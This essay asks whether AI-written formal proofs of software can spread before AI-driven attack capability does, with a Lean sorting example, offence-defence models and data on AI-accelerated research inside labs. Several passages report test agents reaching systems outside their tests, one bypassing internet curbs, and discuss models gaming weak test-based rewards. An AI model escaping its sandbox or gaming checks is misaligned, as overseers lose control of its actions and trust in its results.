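# Slow Spread of Defensive Software Verification and Fast Use of AI Capability Gains

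## The argument and the terms it uses

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a machine checking the proof. The method is decades old, but few programmers have used it, mostly because writing the proofs took so much expert labour. AI systems have now become good at mathematics and code, and so at writing such proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects this to make verification part of ordinary software engineering (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, is funding work towards a similar goal. Its programme thesis (Ammann 2026) proposes expanding AI-enabled modelling and verification because checking has fallen behind the volume of software that AI agents now write.

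If this works, AI would help to produce software without many of the flaws that attackers rely on. The main objection concerns speed, and it has five steps:

1. One skill in mathematics and code serves AI research, attacks on software and verification alike.
2. The laboratory that trains a model can use the skill at once.
3. Verification protects people only after many institutions adopt it.
4. Under short timelines, meaning forecasts that AI able to do most AI research or coding will arrive within a few years, the danger arrives before adoption is complete.
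5. So steering AI development toward verification fails unless the adoption lag shrinks. (The adoption lag is the time between a protective tool or fix being available and its being in use.)

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) come close to this argument in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They observe that many AI capabilities are dual-use, serving both attack and defence, and ask whether automating AI research changes how far defenders can deploy defensive uses before harmful ones spread. They add that institutions respond on timescales that may not speed up when AI does. But the five claims are much stronger than their position. They leave the question open and note that rapid progress could instead jolt governments into reform, and that better AI forecasting could help institutions adapt.

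The single skill in claim 1 is probably the easiest part of the argument to believe. Proving a program correct requires working out what it does on every possible path, and a path where the proof fails sometimes reveals a flaw that an attacker could use. Up to that point, the reasoning is the same for defence and attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that it did not explicitly train its model Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. The ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about defensive work in general, since tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find them.

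Claim 2 is about how few people have to agree. A laboratory that has just trained a model already has the computers to run it and researchers who want to use it. "At once" is still a bit strong. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work among the factors that could reduce the speed-up.

Defense requires many more people to agree than attack does. A proven version of a network library protects a hospital only after the library's maintainers accept it, vendors ship it in their products and the hospital installs it. Ordinary security fixes already stall at these steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, says this happens in critical infrastructure because some systems cannot stop running, some developers have gone out of business, and some equipment works only with the old software. Attackers face looser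 constraints on accuracy, compliance and ethics, according to the review *Organizational Adaptation to Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* treats frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser as an exception with little delay. So claim 3 is much stronger for a water plant than for a browser whose maker sends out updates itself.

Claim 4 depends on forecasts of AI progress and on which danger one has in mind. Verified software can stop attacks that exploit flaws in code, but it does little against a forged message that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

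The conclusion follows from claims 3 and 4 alone, because a defence that comes too late is no use, whoever else has the skill. The shared skill and the laboratory's head start mean that the effort could also do harm. If training AI for verification also produces better attackers and faster AI research, the danger may arrive sooner, before hospitals and water plants have installed the protection. The word "fails" is too blunt, since partial adoption protects those who have adopted the defence.

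### Differential technological development

The strategy that the argument disputes is older than current AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a watertight ban on a technology with large commercial potential is close to impossible in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, but that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which he described as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His leading example was nanotechnology, where he argued that defence systems should be in place before the means of attack reach many independent powers, because a technology that many parties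 share is extremely hard to contain.

Bostrom wrote "implementation" there, but in 2019 he used "development" for both halves of the strategy, in a sentence that the introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes. He may have meant nothing by the change, but it matters for verification. A finished proof counts as a success if the measure is development, but if the measure is implementation, it counts only once people run the software. The five-claim argument in effect uses implementation, the earlier wording, as the measure of the strategy.

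In the 2002 text, Bostrom also called a development neutral for security if it advances offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. A gain in AI's skill at mathematics and code looks neutral by that rule if claim 1 is right, but it is not neutral if one side can use it years before the other.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their model case is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of the market to limit the harm from fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues sort the relevant technologies into four kinds:

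- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk.

Verified software is defensive with respect to AI-aided hacking because it does not change the AI system, but it is a substitute for the flawed program it replaces.

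For the approach to work, someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one lens within broader governance. They also think it can help late in the spread of some harmful technologies, which is a reason to doubt the all-or-nothing form of claim 5. (The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gave the approach that new name.)

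Sandberg, one of the co-authors, writes separately in *Differential Technology Development* that for the strategy to succeed, the protective technology should be simple, act directly on the problem and spread easily. He also warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are hard to judge in advance. Verification acts directly on software flaws, but it does not obviously spread easily, and the AI skill behind it is highly general-purpose.

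Sandberg's most encouraging point is that one funder who sees the value of a protective technology can be enough to get it made, even when the others wrongly pass. This seems right for building a proof tool, but it does not carry over to installing one, because every hospital and water plant decides for itself. Sandberg also gives a cautionary example from the 1960s, when the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, devices that reduce the risk of misuse. The devices were mandatory, but military resentment still delayed their use for many years.

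### Proving a sorting function correct

Suppose a program needs a function that sorts whole numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the function must and must not do. For every input list $x$, the output list $y$ has to meet two conditions. It must be in order,

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n,$$

and every number must occur in $y$ exactly as often as it occurs in $x$. It is easy to forget the second condition. Without it, a function that threw its input away and always returned an empty list would pass.

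Next comes the code. This version is in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically:

```
def place (a : Int) : List Int → List Int
  | []        => [a]
  | b :: rest => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: rest
                 else b :: place a rest

def sort : List Int → List Int
  | []        => []
  | a :: rest => place a (sort rest)
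```

The notation `b :: rest` stands for a list with first item `b` and remaining items `rest`. The function `place` puts a number into an ordered list, checking the items in turn until it reaches a number at least as large. The function `sort` sets the first number aside, sorts the others and then places the first number among them.

The proof needs two facts about `place`. Given a sorted list, it returns a sorted list, and its output contains exactly the old items plus the new one. The first fact depends on how the new number $a$ compares with the first item $b$. If $a \le b$, then $a$ goes in front and the order holds. If $a > b$, then $b$ stays in front, and the next item is either $a$ or the old second item, neither of which is smaller than $b$. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the list. The second fact holds because no branch of the code drops or copies an item. The theorem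 about `sort` follows by induction. An empty list is already sorted, and if `sort` is correct for every list of length $n$, it is also correct for every list of length $n+1$, because it only has to place one more number.

A person or an AI system could make a mistake in that paragraph, so the author also writes the proof in Lean, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Kleppmann points out that this makes proof a good job for AI, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. The kernel is itself software. Lean has had bugs, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

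A proof's trusted base is everything it takes for granted. Here that includes the specification, the kernel, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. The specification is perhaps the riskiest of these. Its two conditions don't limit how long sorting may take. If someone sends this function a million numbers in descending order, it makes about 500 billion comparisons. A server that used it to sort whatever strangers sent would stall on such a list, and the theorem would still be true. Kleppmann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, the hard part will become making sure the specification states the properties people care about.

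### Testing, patching and proving

Suppose the programmer makes a mistake in `place`, so that when the new number equals one already in the list, the function keeps only one of them. Testing means running the function on chosen inputs and checking the results. The faulty version passes on 3, 1, 2 and on any other list without repeated values. Testing every possible list is impractical, since there are about $2 \times 10^{96}$ lists of ten 32-bit numbers. An attempted proof fails at a specific step, the claim that `place` keeps all the old items and adds the new one, because that claim is false when the two numbers are equal.

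Without a proof, the missing numbers may go unnoticed until a user or an attacker finds them. The maintainer then writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw, but the patch doesn't show how many other flaws remain. A proof rules out every violation of the specification, including ones nobody has thought of, though it doesn't protect against problems outside the specification. Users benefit from a patch or a proven replacement only after they install it.

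### Diffusion and the offence-defence balance

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the institutions that need it. Attack methods also diffuse, and they may not need to spread as far. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything.

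The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it as the defender's spending divided by the smallest attacking budget that achieves a chosen level of success. If it takes $3 million to beat a $1 million defence, the figure is one third, and a higher figure means an easier attack. The figure can change as budgets grow. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character*, doubts that one definition can serve every purpose, because people also use the term for the damage done, stability between states and inconvenience. He finds it more useful to ask which way AI shifts the balance.

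Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that, in the search for unknown flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender in the end. A toy calculation, simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability $p$, independently. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender missed, so it expects to have $100\,p(1-p)$ usable flaws. That number rises until $p$ reaches one half, then falls to zero at $p=1$, the point War on the Rocks describes, where the defender has found every flaw.

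The toy version assumes that each discovery protects machines immediately. Let $q$ be the chance that a given machine has installed a patch the defender has produced. The attacker then expects $100\,p(1-pq)$ usable flaws on that machine.

| Chance of finding a flaw ($p$) | Usable flaws, every patch installed ($q=1$) | Usable flaws, half of patches installed ($q=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
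| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

When $q$ is one half or lower, every improvement in finding flaws helps the attacker. A proof can reduce the 100 flaws to nearly zero in the version the maintainers publish, at least for flaws the specification covers, but it does not change the chance that a given machine runs that version.

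## How AI laboratories put a new skill to use in research and attack

Claim 2, that a laboratory can use a new skill at once, seems almost trivially true if it means only that the skill is available on the first day. The skill can still take months to change how fast anyone works, and the laboratories have published enough about themselves to give a rough idea of that delay.

### Training on answers a machine can check

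Laboratories first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then refine it for particular kinds of work (post-training). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, gains increasingly come from post-training, and models have improved especially in mathematics, coding and working on their own. Mathematics and code probably stand out because a machine can check the answers.

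A common post-training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. With the sorting function as the task, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes many versions of the function, perhaps 64.
2. A program checks each version and returns a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that versions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

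The simplest form of the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_i$ for one of its attempts, $p_\theta(y_i)$ for the probability that it writes that attempt, $r_i$ for the reward and $\bar r$ for the average reward. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, each bracket is zero and the model learns nothing. So the laboratory needs a steady supply of tasks that its current model gets right only some of the time, and each better model uses up part of that supply.

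Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method can be repeated on a huge number of tasks. But the reward is only as reliable as the checker. The easiest checker to set up for code is a set of tests, which the faulty version of `place` from the previous section could pass. In ordinary programming that would be one bug, but in training it is worse because the faulty version earns the full reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

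A proof checker doesn't have this weakness. The faulty function has no valid proof, so the model earns nothing until it writes a correct function. If the specification is incomplete, however, the function that always returns an empty list could still earn the full reward.

Verification tools can also be used to train AI models, which their designers may not intend. A tool that lets people state and prove properties of ordinary programs also lets a laboratory turn those programs into training tasks with a reliable reward. A public library of specifications supplies more tasks, and a better automatic prover checks answers faster. Defenders would want to publish all of these because open tools spread more easily, and laboratories could then use them for training. So the overlap in claim 1 applies to the tools as well as the skill.

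How much this speeds up general capability depends on two open questions. The first is whether a model that improves on checkable tasks also improves on messy ones. IFP, an American think tank, lists a failure to transfer among the things that could limit AI progress, and gives mathematics as its example of a field where answers are easy to check. The second is whether checkable tasks are scarce. If laboratories already have more of them than they can train on, extra ones add little. The best evidence on scarcity comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that a lack of data would seriously hold the company back over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

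The effect is probably real but small for now. It would grow if tests became inadequate, for instance because models were writing programs too large for tests to catch the important mistakes. Laboratories would then want proof checkers for their own training, regardless of what defenders did.

### Inside the laboratory before release

When training ends, the laboratory has a model that nobody else can use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three such models at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic's staff were using its best internal model for research while the public had a weaker one.

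AI laboratories use a new skill mostly for code and experiments. The clearest measurement comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each model it releases and describes in *When AI builds itself*. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

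Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world gain, since the figure depends on how much waste the starting code contains. The figure is better evidence of the trend across models and of how they compare with a person. The test also resembles a training task, with a fixed goal and an automatic check, so one would expect models to do unusually well on it.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) a more open-ended problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry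 over cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production codebase in May 2026. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it is probably a low estimate because the remainder includes lines that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

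In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic rates each kind of work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

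"Leads" is a weaker word than it sounds, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result. The ratings are also uncertain, since no standard method exists for making them and Anthropic used AI systems to judge AI-generated work. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for shared enthusiasm among the raters to explain fully.

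On 6 September, OpenAI announced a similar milestone in *Research acceleration* (2026). It had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research staff log 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, and the median researcher among those using coding agents goes through more than $600 of model usage a day at public prices.

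These figures measure effort, and an agent can spend a workday on something useless. People had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### How much faster the research goes

In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the speedup in research was almost certainly less than eightfold.

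There is a way to see why. Suppose an engineer used to spend a share $c$ of the day writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and discussion, and suppose each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. Even if writing code took no time at all, output could rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

An engineer who spent half the day writing code could at most double their output, even if AI made the coding instant. To reach 8 times, they would have had to spend seven eighths of the day on it, and few engineers do. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, uses a ceiling of this kind to work out what Anthropic's figure implies. Either the other work has also become faster or the new code needs less of it, and probably both are true. Anthropic mentions that staff now build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup,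 which is useful but presumably less valuable per line than their earlier work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of the overall effect. It was published on 5 November, after a study from 12 August to 29 October in which METR had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

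Anthropic combines its benchmark scores into one index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate has increased as newer models have been added. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

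A faster index doesn't prove that AI caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had contributed heavily in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous AI work still contributed less.

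The figure may well be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning improves most, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. That conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, because outsiders can test only models they have access to, and the most recent acceleration shows up largely in models that Anthropic had kept to itself. For the same reason, outsiders cannot confirm the figure.

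METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much. METR also compared Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

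Staff estimates of their own productivity are much less useful. In informal polls in October, people using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed doesn't show how fast the company is moving. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey behind an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and wording. More importantly for the argument here, the May review said Anthropic's case had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. The danger in claim 4 could therefore arise before AI can work alone.

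A doubling is also not yet a feedback loop, in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than that work gets harder. METR saw a significant risk of such a loop because it found no strong bottleneck to further acceleration, though it warned that it might have missed one. IFP leaves open that even full automation would only keep progress on its present trend, which could happen if the easy improvements run out and AI labour goes into making up for their loss.

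Two limits matter most, computing power and people. The usual way to calculate their effect is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also cites. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the job would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would still take as long as before.

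Part of that last fifth is waiting for experiments. An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. METR saw no sign that computing power would seriously constrain Anthropic within a year. Human review is already a constraint. Anthropic reports that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude and its users now produce it. The company has added an automatic reviewer, which it found would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer would have missed the rest, which is a reason to keep people in the process.

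Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done, without showing them the outcome. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This doesn't show that AI has overtaken researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. AI could still be useful as a second opinion, but I would not expect a laboratory to hand over its research agenda because of these results.

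### From coding skill to attack

Like a long software job, an attack on a computer network has many steps, most of them ordinary, and failure at one can end the attempt. If an agent completes each step with probability $s$, independently of the others, it completes $n$ steps in a row with probability $s^n$.

| Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Steps completed half the time |
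|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% more than triples the success rate on the whole job, though it looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps. The table only illustrates the mechanism, because real agents can notice mistakes and try again, and real defenders can interrupt them. It shows why better general reliability in code is enough to make a model much better at attack, even if the laboratory doesn't train for it. This fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview gained its ability to exploit flaws.

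The length of jobs that models can finish has grown quickly. METR measures it by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The length now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter standard of completing 80% of tasks. These are software tasks, and a model that can finish a 12-hour programming job will not necessarily finish a 12-hour intrusion.

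As with proofs, a machine can check whether a break-in succeeded, so a laboratory could train for break-ins directly with reinforcement learning. IFP describes the release of Mythos as a significant jump in cyber capability and worries that automated research could bring jumps of that size far more often. During 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems that were not part of the tests.

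Claim 2 blurs a difference between research and attack, though those incidents are exceptions to it. A laboratory can use a new skill for research on the day training ends, because it wants faster research. It has no comparable wish to attack anyone. Criminals and hostile governments do, but they don't have the model, so they have to wait until the laboratory releases it, someone steals it or another developer catches up. The discussion of short timelines below covers how soon that might happen. For attack, then, most of the people who would use a new skill can't do so "at once", even though the laboratory could.

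### How close to instant

Even inside a laboratory, people take time to put a new AI skill to use. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits. That share took another fifteen months to pass 80%, although the engineers worked for the company that made the tool, had good reason to use it, and needed no outside approval. Much of the delay surely came from the time it took to improve the models, so fifteen months is an upper limit on how long the staff took to change their habits. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

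I think the typical lag within a laboratory is between weeks and a few months. That is much longer than "at once", but the argument still holds if the defenders' lag is a good deal longer.

Delaying a model's release keeps it from attackers but also from most defenders, while the laboratory's own researchers continue to use it, as with the three unreleased Anthropic models. IFP is concerned that automated research could widen the gap between what a company uses internally and what everyone else can get. Very little of that early use goes to protection. In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work, a figure it calls conservative. Safety work on its own models is also different from repairing a hospital's software.

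Training pauses have more effect. After the July incident, OpenAI paused pre-release reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Research in general continued, and the company said it did not "halt all research", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The two-week pause lasted about an eighth of the time in which task lengths now double.

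In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A model that can't use tools can't run experiments or edit a codebase, so this pause stops the internal use that the August pause left alone, at least for the strongest models.

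Both pauses were one company's decision, and Anthropic's pace over the same months was still about double its old rate. But the pauses show something the argument leaves out, that a laboratory can stop using a skill about as quickly as it can start, because so few people have to agree.

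## What AI has done to the cost of proving software correct

Two projects supply the standard figures for how much work it took to prove software correct before AI could help. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can access which parts of the machine. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took 20 person-years, according to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* The team behind the proof estimated that this could fall to 8. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) attributes about 11 of the 20 person-years to the proof of seL4 itself and the rest to frameworks and tools.

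CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. According to the essay, it took 6 person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives about three person-years for the first version, which had 42,000 lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The two figures probably cover different stages of the work.

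### A rule of thumb for larger programs

The cost of proving software correct seems to grow faster than the software does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from the few existing measurements that proof effort grows with the square of code size. Effort is proportional to the length of the proof, which grows with the square of the specification's length, and the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code. One likely reason is that a larger program has both more functions and more facts that every function must keep true, such as that two programs never own the same piece of memory, and the proof has to cover each pairing of function and fact.

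If a reference project of $L$ lines took $P$ person-years, a project of $n$ lines needs

$$\text{effort} = \frac{P}{a}\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2$$

person-years, where $a$ is how many times faster AI makes the work. With seL4 as the reference, $L$ is 10,000 and $P$ is 20. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it needs a hundred times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. A tenfold speed-up from AI reduces that to 200, which would still occupy 40 people for five years if they could divide the work perfectly.

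The essay suggests several widely used open-source programs as candidates for verification. The rule gives these costs for them, in person-years, with Linux for comparison:

| Program | Lines of code | Without AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (virtual machines) | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib (compression) | 55,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| libcurl (file transfer) | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 | 44 |
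| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Because the effort grows with the square of a program's length, a team that works 100 times faster can handle a program only 10 times as long. The essay sets the most effort anyone could plausibly put in at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of what it took to write the Linux kernel. With that much effort, a team could handle about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million.

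These estimates rest on very little data. The constants come from one project, the link between specification and code comes from parts of the same project, and the figures leave out the work of writing the specification. Extrapolating from 10,000 lines to 40 million on that basis is close to guesswork. Effort may also not have to grow with the square of program size. Suppose a 100,000-line program splits into ten parts of 10,000 lines, and the proof of each part needs only the specifications of the others. Then the rule gives 10 × 20 = 200 person-years instead of 2,000, before any help from AI. Most existing programs wouldn't split so cleanly, but designers who plan for verification from the start could come closer.

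The essay estimated that $a$ would reach between 3 and 10 over the next few years. In mathematics competitions, AI systems finished in about a hundredth of the time allowed to people. Studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown. The essay gave more weight to the programmer studies, which is reasonable because real verification involves messy code and unclear requirements.

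### Proofs that agents wrote in 2026

Ebner's SafeJIT is the easiest 2026 result to compare with seL4, because it is a complete program of similar size. It is a small JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs the code in web pages. Like browser engines, it has a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates frequently used code into machine instructions as the code runs. Attackers target these compilers because they can choose the code being compiled. AI agents directed by one researcher wrote both the engine and its proof between 23 October and 20 November 2026. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proof about 485,000 lines of Lean.

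The theorem states that the finished program never crashes, whatever input it receives. For example, it never runs an illegal instruction or touches memory that the operating system has not given it. The theorem doesn't cover whether the engine computes the right answers. It applies to the machine instructions themselves, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The main things that still have to be trusted are a mathematical model of the processor and another of how Linux treats a running program.

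The researcher, Ebner, wrote about 180 prompts. Of these, 68 were some version of "please continue", but a few of the others mattered a great deal. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agents were not using separation logic, a method that lets a proof about one piece of memory ignore the rest. Switching to it meant converting about 28,000 lines of proof. Left alone, the agents might have continued with an approach that got slower as the proof grew.

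By the rule of thumb, 6,500 lines should take about 8 person-years, or between 4 and 5 if the reference is only the seL4-specific share. One person's four weeks is about 0.08 person-years, which puts $a$ between 60 and 110, far above the essay's range, and the researcher probably wasn't working on it full time. But seL4's proof established that the kernel meets its specification, which is a stronger claim than never crashing. SafeJIT also handles only part of JavaScript, was designed (mostly by AI agents) to be easy to prove, and reused groundwork from an earlier agent-written proof of a small operating system. Ebner has not yet released the proof, so outsiders can't run the checker on it.

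SafeJIT also gives weak support for the rule that proof length grows with the square of code length. An early version had 4,400 lines of C and 194,000 lines of proof. The final code was about 1.5 times as long and the proof 2.5 times as long, slightly more than the square would give, but the later version also covered a second type of processor and harder features. Ebner's more interesting claim is that length no longer matters much, because most of the proof is long but easy. Once agents had written the specifications for the second processor, several of them worked in parallel and finished the remaining proofs in three days. The rule doesn't account for splitting the work this way.

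Microsoft has worked on verifying code that engineers wrote for use in products, in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent many memory errors. Some of that code was already in SymCrypt, and some was experimental. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where AI agents prove that it matches the published cryptographic standard. The whole Lean development has 237,000 lines, or about 14 for each line of Rust, compared with 75 for SafeJIT, whose proofs had to cover individual machine instructions.

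Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars, all 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000, presumably excluding the time of the experts who reviewed the specifications. They do not quantify the productivity gain, since the tools and AI models kept changing. Early on, it took about six months to verify one component of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys that should resist quantum computers. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify another entire algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Some of that gain comes from better tools and reusable libraries rather than from AI.

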